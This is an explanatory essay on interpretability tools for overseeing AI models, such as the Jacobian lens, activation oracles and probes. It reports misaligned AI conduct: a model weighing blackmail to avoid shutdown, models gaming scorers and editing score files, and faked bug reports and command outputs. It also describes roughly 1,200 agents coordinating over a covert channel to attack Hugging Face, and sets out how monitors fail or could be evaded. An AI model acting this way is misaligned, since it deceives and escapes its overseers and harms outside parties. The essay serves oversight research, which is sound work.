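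*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, tries both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

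Anthropic's researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should be working with. The Jacobian lens recovered that word most reliably on all six. They also tried a *tuned lens*, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It tended to show the answer from early on and skip the steps in between, so predicting the output better made it less useful for following the model's reasoning.

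### The J-space

The lens provides one vector for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so weighted sums of these vectors can usually produce any activation. The *J-space* is the narrower set of activations that are sums of only a few of these vectors, normally at most 25, with positive weights.

For example, take a plane with three lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and allow only one at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. The activation (3, −0.3) is not on any of these rays, and the nearest point on them is (3, 0). That point is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder, (0, −0.3), is its non-J-space component.

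In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Anthropic's researchers made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average activation for other concepts.

They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they swapped its chosen concept for another. When they swapped only the J-space components, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remaining 93% or so, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials, and in none if they also held the J-space part at its normal values.

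This result is partly a consequence of building the lens from directions that affect what a model says. Experiments on silent reasoning are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without mentioning it. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. For 90 two-step prompts like this, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part produced the answer that fitted the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the J-space part was held fixed.

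Exchanging the two animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the two answers. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. However, Nanda, who repeated the main experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, found the two kinds of exchange about equally effective in some of his prompts. "France" and "Paris", for example, might share a general direction for Frenchness in that model, though he thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

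The lens can also read a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it listed "fight" before Sonnet began the next line, which would have ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "the morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning". Researchers had trouble finding this kind of backward planning in most open models. This is one example, and the change extended only one word back from the rhyme.

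Exchanges often fail. The researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, such as questions about a country's capital or language. The answer followed the exchange in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, the exchange worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. *J-Space* concludes that these concepts are reusable but do not fully control the answer. The model may also represent numbers in directions that the lens does not capture.

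### What a model can do without the J-space

Much of what controls a model's behaviour does not pass through the J-space, which makes the lens less useful to an overseer. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. Asked to name the language, Sonnet said French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Sonnet answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings in all three tasks, so seeing it there did not show that the model was using the J-space to do the task.

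Information can also guide behaviour without appearing in the readings. Sonnet can continue a text while breaking its lines at a consistent width, which requires tracking the number of characters. During this task the lens listed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model tracked the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the researchers asked about it.

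To test a wider range of abilities, the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. They compared the resulting performance with that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Almost unaffected, even by the heaviest suppression | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
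| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without choices |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies and simple ciphers |

Suppression also hurt performance on school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

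Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" and that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. The results in the table don't fully match this summary, since the model did worse on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice examinations. In the full paper, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whatever operation the context calls for, and bypasses it for well-practised routines.

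The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes conscious in a brain when it enters a small shared store that many specialised systems can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They also list differences, including that a transformer lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a thought in a brain. Patrick Butlin and three other commentators doubt that the J-space coordinates the rest of the network as a workspace would, because nobody has shown that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules.

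Nanda believes that models have a kind of working memory and regards the lens as a rough way to read it. He reasons that it helps to represent a concept along one shared direction when many circuits use it, but that any direction will do for information that one circuit writes and only one other reads. A goal that served only one narrow routine might therefore never appear as a word in the lens.

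### Audits with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers used the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down the same day. While the model read the messages, the lens listed "leverage", the fragment "black" (from "blackmail"), "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional".

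They then removed the lens vectors for 28 words and fragments related to tests, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The number of runs with a blackmail attempt rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined in the other 167, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The result suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. But removing any set of directions may make a model behave oddly, so the case would be stronger if removing the directions for 28 unrelated words didn't have the same effect. Some of the removed words, such as "fake" and "experiment", also have meanings unrelated to testing a model.

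The experiment changed what the model believed about its situation, but did not show where any inclination to blackmail was stored. The word "blackmail" in the readings does not show this either, because a model has to understand the opportunity for blackmail in order to reject it, and the unedited model rejected it every time. Chalmers makes this objection to lists of concepts, and the paper acknowledges that the lens does not show how the listed words fit together.

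The researchers also tested the lens on two model organisms. The first came from MacDiarmid and others, who had trained a model on documents about cheating in coding tasks and then rewarded it for such cheating. The model became misaligned in other ways too, and later safety training fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in long coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made it start each reply with "I". At that word, the lens listed terms such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a model without this training.

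These words were already common after the model was trained on the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the documents' topic rather than an intention to cheat. However, reinforcement learning made them more frequent and safety training made them less frequent, which fits an intention to cheat better.

The other model organism came from an *auditing game* that Marks and others ran in 2025. They had trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding that it did so. At the start of the model's replies, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even for the question "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for an ordinary model, and the logit lens did not find them in the trained one.

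This is a good result for a method that needs no training on examples of hidden objectives. But the researchers knew the objective, so they could pick out the two telling words from a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat". Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice those words without knowing the objective. The auditor would then know that the model's training had something to do with reward and bias, but not which specific behaviors it had learned, such as putting chocolate in banana bread.

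### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Lists of single tokens express goals poorly. For example, "blackmail" has no single token in Claude's vocabulary, and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. More elaborate methods train a language model to describe activations in words.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher records an activation from the model under study, inserts it into the oracle's activations at a placeholder in a prompt, and asks a question such as "What is this model trying to do?". The oracle learns from examples with known answers. Karvonen and others developed the method into a general-purpose tool in December 2025. They reported that oracles could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that did not appear in the text the model was reading.

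One online demonstration applies an oracle to every token as a language model writes a program. It displays the model's immediate aim, such as what the next block of code is for, before the model writes that block. Its creators call these aims instrumental goals. By the definitions used here, they are candidate plans that still need the second half of the test, because the oracle might be guessing from the code so far, as an experienced programmer could. The case for a plan would be much stronger if changing the activation to one that the oracle describes differently also changed the next block to match the new description.

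A *natural language autoencoder* can be trained without correct answers. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a passage of text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both networks when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original.

However, the text need not be true. Suppose an activation is either 1 or 0. The verbaliser could write "The user is a sailor" for 1 and "The user is a baker" for 0, and the reconstructor could learn to turn these sentences back into the right numbers. The reconstruction would be perfect even if no user had ever mentioned a job. Real autoencoders start from language models that already use words with their ordinary meanings, which discourages such codes, but training the two networks together can still produce them.

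*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a variant called the *oracle lens*. The researchers first train the reconstructor to turn a phrase into the activation pattern typical of a model that is about to say it. They then freeze the reconstructor and train an oracle to suggest phrases whose patterns add up to the activation. Because the reconstructor no longer changes, training cannot lead the oracle to use a private code. In the blackmail test, this method produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him" where the Jacobian lens had listed fragments. But it accounted for only about 31% of the variance in the activations and reconstructed them considerably less well than natural language autoencoders do.

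### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An overseer who has the original model can look for a goal that fine-tuning added by comparing the original with the fine-tuned version. In 2025, Minder and others ran both versions on unrelated text and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, for example, might start writing about baking. The trace is so clear partly because such narrow training overfits. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace, so a model trained on varied material may be much harder to read this way.

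*Diff interpretation tuning*, also from 2025, has the fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Researchers first make many fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known change, such as a hidden habit that a certain phrase triggers. They then train one small adapter, similar to a LoRA correction, so that any of these copies answers correctly when asked how it differs from the original. To read an unknown change, they attach the adapter to the copy that has it and ask the same question. This reads the weights indirectly, through their effect on the answer. An adapter trained only on trigger phrases may report a trigger phrase whatever the real change was.

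### How the methods compare

Anthropic's researchers gave a language model acting as an automated investigator one of three tools for studying Claude Opus 4.6: the Jacobian lens, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts, and a second model scored the investigator's answers and evidence out of ten.

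The investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the natural language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, but much worse on the other two. In one of those two, a model gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one, because the prompt described a reward for even numbers. On that transcript, the investigator scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. The lens listed "reward", but the investigator could not tell from single words whether the model had registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal.

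The comparison favours the autoencoder because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that had relied on it. In the other difficult transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The lens output contained nothing Russian at those positions, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost marks. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder's output may have described one that didn't exist. A better test than running either tool again would be to ablate a direction for "Russian" before the word "vodka" and check whether the model then replied in English.

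The researchers also compared the two methods' ability to detect when a model recognises a test. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in a set of Opus 4.6 transcripts. A simple score from the Jacobian lens, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time. That is a fairly strong relationship, but because flagged positions are so rare, searching for them with this score would produce many false alarms. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the remaining positions would produce about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 correct detections. Nanda also expects many false positives, and sees the lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for an investigator to check.

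None of these comparisons shows whether reading a model's internals is better than questioning the model. The auditing game provides some evidence. Marks and others asked four teams to find the hidden objective of the model that liked chocolate in recipes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data and experimented with the model's behaviour, so they did not rely on interpretability alone, and one team's failure is weak evidence of what conversation can achieve.

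*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring one country. All were trained not to admit the behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that had other language models write many varied prompts for the model being tested. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools worked well on their own but did not improve the investigator's results, perhaps because it used them too little or could not separate useful readings from noise.

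Questioning a model persistently and from many angles is therefore a strong test of what it is hiding, unlike asking it outright. Such benchmarks probably favour questioning, because the researchers trained each model to show its hidden behaviour often enough for them to confirm that it was there. Questioning would reveal much less about a goal that affected behaviour only in rare circumstances. Internal methods might do better, but only if the goal left a trace in the activations while it was inactive, as "reward" and "bias" did when the model was multiplying 17 by 23.

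### Catching an invented account

A language model trained to describe activations will produce a fluent description whether or not it has found anything. It may also be right for the wrong reason. Activations preserve much of the text that a model has read, so an oracle could recover the text and then guess what a model would probably be thinking. Several checks can expose this:

- Give another language model only the text and ask it the same question. If it answers equally well, the activations may have added nothing.
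- Replace the activation with one from an unrelated text. The description should change completely.
- Run the method on models with no hidden goal. A method that finds secret intentions in these as well is useless as an alarm.
- Change the activation in line with the description, and see whether the model's behaviour follows.

The last check is the most demanding, and a training experiment shows what it can establish. Anthropic's researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on these reflections, teaching it to base them on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on its progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and faked one. On a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is an outright lie, the training lowered its average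 score from 0.25 to 0.07.

After training, the lens listed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" just before the model wrote its report. When the researchers ablated the vectors for 176 words of this kind, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25, so it did not simply reduce honesty in general. In this case, the behaviour depended on something the words named.

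A second test gave a less clear result. The model played roles such as a medical consultant whose instructions contained a hidden order to mislead people. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 ethical words raised it to 0.23. But the ablation also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of its effect was unrelated to the training. Much of the improvement therefore depended on something other than those words.

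## Do these findings tell overseers where to look?

An overseer of a commercial AI system might hope to use findings like these as a map, checking the places where a harmful goal or plan is likely to be. That would work only if four premises are true:

1. What steers a model towards harm is held in a bounded place, small enough to inspect.
2. Our tools can find that place and show that the model uses what is there.
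3. The readings stay reliable on the strongest models, including models that recognise tests or that developers have trained against the readings.
4. Looking there catches more harm, for the same effort, than looking elsewhere.

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to all four. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. For some of the programs this was impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

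METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents found each other. They all installed software from the same internal store, and each could see traces of what the others had installed. They used the store as a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

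### Is the harmful influence in one bounded place?

Experiments that fine-tune models on bad examples from a narrow domain best support the first premise. In one model, removing a few persona directions during this training prevented broader misalignment entirely, but removing them after training eliminated only about a third of it.

The July agents fit the premise less well. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Their next actions depended partly on text that another agent had written, and searching their weights would not have revealed the assignments.

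The weights alone did not determine how likely an agent was to misbehave, either. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments that measured how often a model broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and software that OpenAI supplies for its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the plainer prompts used in research.

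A defender of the premise could reply that messages and prompts only affect a network that is disposed to act on them. At least one agent read about the attack, recognised it as malicious and did not join. Overseers would then need to look for a disposition, such as a readiness to help other agents cheat, which might be a direction like the persona directions. METR could not test this, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

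However, the agents' shared plan did have a bounded place. OpenAI estimates that one section of the software store held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. So the first premise can be true of a group of agents if "place" includes text outside any network, but an overseer would not learn to look there from research on the insides of networks.

### Can the tools find it and show that the model uses it?

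Some audits of Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one in which the model failed to find a bug in code, then decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The Jacobian lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word connected with deception. In another audit, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system's performance as it was supposed to. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

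These readings are taken when the model makes its decision, which is when an overseer would most want them. Showing that the model used this information would still require an intervention.

The same paper warns that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass what the lens can read, as other automatic processing does. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a Spanish text without relying on its J-space, and a model that has cheated on thousands of training tasks might cheat without relying on it too. There is no clear case of this yet. Training had rewarded the July agents for cheating, but they still discussed it at length in their reasoning, so it had not become automatic for them.

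A reading can also miss a disposition that is inactive at the time. In the model organism trained to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words connected with deception only when the request involved coding, so an overseer who used the lens only on ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current lines of research, in interpretability or outside it, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. His reasons are that the tools make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check their readings against, and that the absence of deception is very hard to prove, since someone who finds no sign of it may have missed it.

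One commenter replied that overseers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that explanations so far account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. A third objected that sparse autoencoders' reconstructions could carry unnoticed information, for example in the exact values of the features.

The second premise is therefore much safer for positive findings than for negative ones. An overseer who reads "fake" in an activation can change that activation and see whether the behaviour changes, but she has no such test if she reads nothing suspicious.

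### Would the readings hold up on the strongest models?

The usual argument for looking inside models is that a capable enough deceptive system could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also hopes that seeing inside models would let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering each one by trial as they do now. Nanda once accepted this kind of argument, but now thinks people who make it hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems.

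One of those problems arises when developers train a model against a reading. The agent on the number line, for example, keeps two copies of its goal, a = 3 and b = 3, and moves by sign(a − x). Suppose developers train a probe to read a, penalise the network whenever the probe reads 3, and still reward the agent for reaching 3. Training can then set a to 0 and make the agent move by sign(b − x), so that the probe no longer reads 3 but the agent still goes there.

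The developers can avoid this by never using the probe in training. That takes some restraint, because once the probe has detected a fault, using it to train the fault out looks like a good idea.

Readings can change even when nobody trains against them. Training Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own reflections made ethical words more common in its lens readings and also improved its behaviour. But developers train every commercial model in how to talk, and this training might sometimes improve the readings more than the behaviour.

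The evidence is better for models that recognise tests. Overseers can detect that recognition in the activations and suppress it, as Anthropic's researchers did in the blackmail experiment. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic studied test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model.

So the third premise has some support in models that recognise tests, but very little in models under pressure to hide something from the tool itself.

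### Does looking inside catch more for the same effort?

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, argues that any goal of interpretability can probably be achieved better without it, especially countering deception. In *AuditBench*, varied questioning beat tools that read a model's internals, which is consistent with that argument.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the alert was traced to agents using an improvised message board, and that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet as early as late May. The testing continued anyway. Readings from activations would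 have added little, because OpenAI did not act on the warnings it already had.

But network alerts go off only after an agent has done something, and a model's behaviour can be ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a model may fail a safety test because it lacks the ability or because failing serves some other goal. An overseer who sees only the failure cannot tell which explanation is right.

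Activations can also contain an objection that never reaches the text. Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, giving the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" immediately afterwards, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, with no sign of the conflict in its reply.

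A trained probe takes very little compute to run. At each token, a linear probe on the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b multiplies each of 2,880 activations by a weight, while the model uses about 5.1 billion weights. The probe adds less than a millionth to the arithmetic, whereas having a second model of the same size read the transcript roughly doubles it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to train the probe on and checking the cases it flags.

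Benchmarks may also make alternatives to reading a model's internals look more effective than they are on real products. A commenter on Nanda's post notes that AI companies work much harder to make their products sound friendly than researchers do with model organisms. Questioning a real product might therefore reveal less than questioning a model organism, and the product's internals would be relatively more informative. This prediction is plausible but unconfirmed.

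The fourth premise is probably false for misbehaviour that agents write about openly, since reading the text is enough. Nobody has made a fair comparison for models that conceal what they are doing.

### What each place shows, misses and costs

| Where to look | What it can show | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after fine-tuning | That training changed something, and sometimes on what subject | Goals that come from the prompt, and abilities the model already had | Access to the model before and after, plus experiments to interpret the difference |
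| Activations at decision points | Unspoken considerations, such as recognising a test | Well-practised behaviour, and dispositions inactive at that moment | Access to the running model, and staff to check false alarms |
| Reasoning text | Reasons and intended steps in ordinary language | Steps the model takes without writing them down | A second model to read very long transcripts |
| Agents' files and messages | Plans that several agents share | Private reasons, and channels nobody has found | Finding the channels and matching messages to agents |
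| Training data and rewards | Which behaviour training reinforced | What the model learnt from being rewarded | Reviewing enormous numbers of past runs |

Comparing weights suits narrow questions, such as how a customer's fine-tuning changed a model the overseer already knows. It is much less useful after large-scale reinforcement learning, which spreads small changes through almost every weight matrix. Developers can instead train a skill into a chosen part of the network, but only if they thought of the skill beforehand.

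Overseers also need someone to grant them access to weights and activations, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. METR could read what the main July model had written but could not run it, so its investigators could not ablate a direction or test how the model would have acted in a slightly different situation.

Overseers can read messages between agents without special tools, but the messages are easy to overlook. The section of the software store that OpenAI copied for the investigation contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with "zz", a prefix that put the agents' messages at the top of their listings. Most of those entries were fragments of files. The agents also used other channels, including an outside file-sharing service.

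The messages can explain behaviour that would otherwise look like incompetence. Some agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into, which almost guaranteed they would fail. They did it because "recruiters" on the board had asked them to. If the crash made the store load a modified, easier version of the program, hundreds of other agents could use the trick. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* worries that future coordination may not be obvious from any single agent's transcript, even with a monitor that sends the right alerts. An overseer would then have to read the transcripts and messages together, as METR did.

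Training records can show where such behaviour came from. In one earlier training run that OpenAI reviewed, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reports that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July model. Agents also occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and training reinforced this too.

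The test itself was another cause, and OpenAI could have found it by checking the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Developers can repair or remove such tasks without a theory of the model's goals.

But a record of rewards cannot show what a model learnt from them. An agent rewarded for copying the answer might have learnt to seek reward, to explore its surroundings when stuck, or only to copy answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask which motives drove such incidents and how training produced them. METR's own agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the July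 behaviour.

### How long reasoning text will stay readable

In July, the agents' written reasoning was the most informative place to look. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the researchers could read in it why the agents had joined the attack, and the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents did try to falsify other records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain a command whose displayed output an agent had faked, although all the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests. But the agents did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's attempts to avoid training on reasoning text may mean the agents never learnt to guard against graders reading it. If so, the reasoning stayed informative because training had not given the agents a reason to disguise it.

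OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company was judging its own system in hindsight. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions.

METR's experience shows how hard it can be to read agents' transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so the researchers delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data for one chart, and its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. When one agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear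 that this was deceptive.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes problems like these as a sign that monitoring reasoning may not be a very effective defence. That goes a little further than the evidence, because METR's analysts had to reconstruct a week of events involving over a thousand agents, while a monitor only has to detect that one agent is discussing stolen passwords. The analysts' work does show what people face after an alarm, when they have to work out quickly what is going on.

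In a 2025 paper, Korbak and others, including several OpenAI researchers, described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents (Gizmodo discusses the paper in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). The text is valuable because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate results, as Nanda also argues. But nothing guarantees that developers will keep building models that reason in text, or that the text will keep reflecting how the model reached its answer.

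Training could easily make a model's written reasoning less honest. If developers penalise a model for reasoning openly about cheating but still reward it for finishing tasks by any means, it scores best by cheating without mentioning it. According to a comment on the METR report, some training is safer, such as a separate stage that rewards only clear writing, because nothing there rewards the model for cheating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

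A bigger change would be for models to reason in vectors instead of text, which researchers call "neuralese". A model that fed a late layer's vector back to its early layers, instead of a written token, could take many steps, each depending on the last, without writing anything. Developers might want this because a vector can hold far more information than a token. With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, one token can convey at most about 18 bits, while a vector of 2,880 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 46,000 bits.

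A commenter on Nanda's post thinks it reasonably likely that the models we most want to control will reason this way, and so favours safeguards that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. If models did reason this way, overseers would have to use probes and interventions instead. The Sokoban network shows that this is possible in principle, although its map-like hidden state made its plans easier to read than a language model's would be.

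### One layer among several

Nanda still wants overseers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. For early powerful systems, he would probably start by monitoring their reasoning.

Combining defences helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose a text monitor and an activation probe each miss 20% of harmful plans. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same plans. An activation oracle that mostly recovers the text a model has read would miss nearly the same plans as the text monitor, so adding it would help little, however accurate it looked by itself.

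This requires less than the fourth premise does. A probe that catches fewer harmful plans than a text monitor is still worth using if it catches some that the monitor misses, especially since it takes so few resources to run. The third premise also becomes easier to meet, because a model would have to defeat several kinds of reading at once.

Internal tools can also improve other tests. Nanda suggests setting traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and editing its written reasoning so that the model appears to have already concluded that it is not being tested. Suppressing the activations involved in recognizing a test serves the same purpose. The overseer then judges the model by its behavior, without having to trust an interpretation of its thinking.

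A layer of oversight only helps if someone responds to what it finds. Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending its reasoning monitors, aiming to cover every model that can use tools, and it wants each alert to reach staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. For Astra, OpenAI also monitors all tool use by outside customers, at what its overview calls "significant compute cost". It also sees a need for auditing methods that go beyond reasoning text.

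An overseer with limited time should probably start with the agents' actions, written output and messages to one another, because she can read these without deciding in advance what to look for. Activations are most useful when she has a specific question that the text doesn't answer, such as whether the model had detected that it was being tested. If something has already gone wrong, she should check the training rewards before anyone uses them to train the next model.
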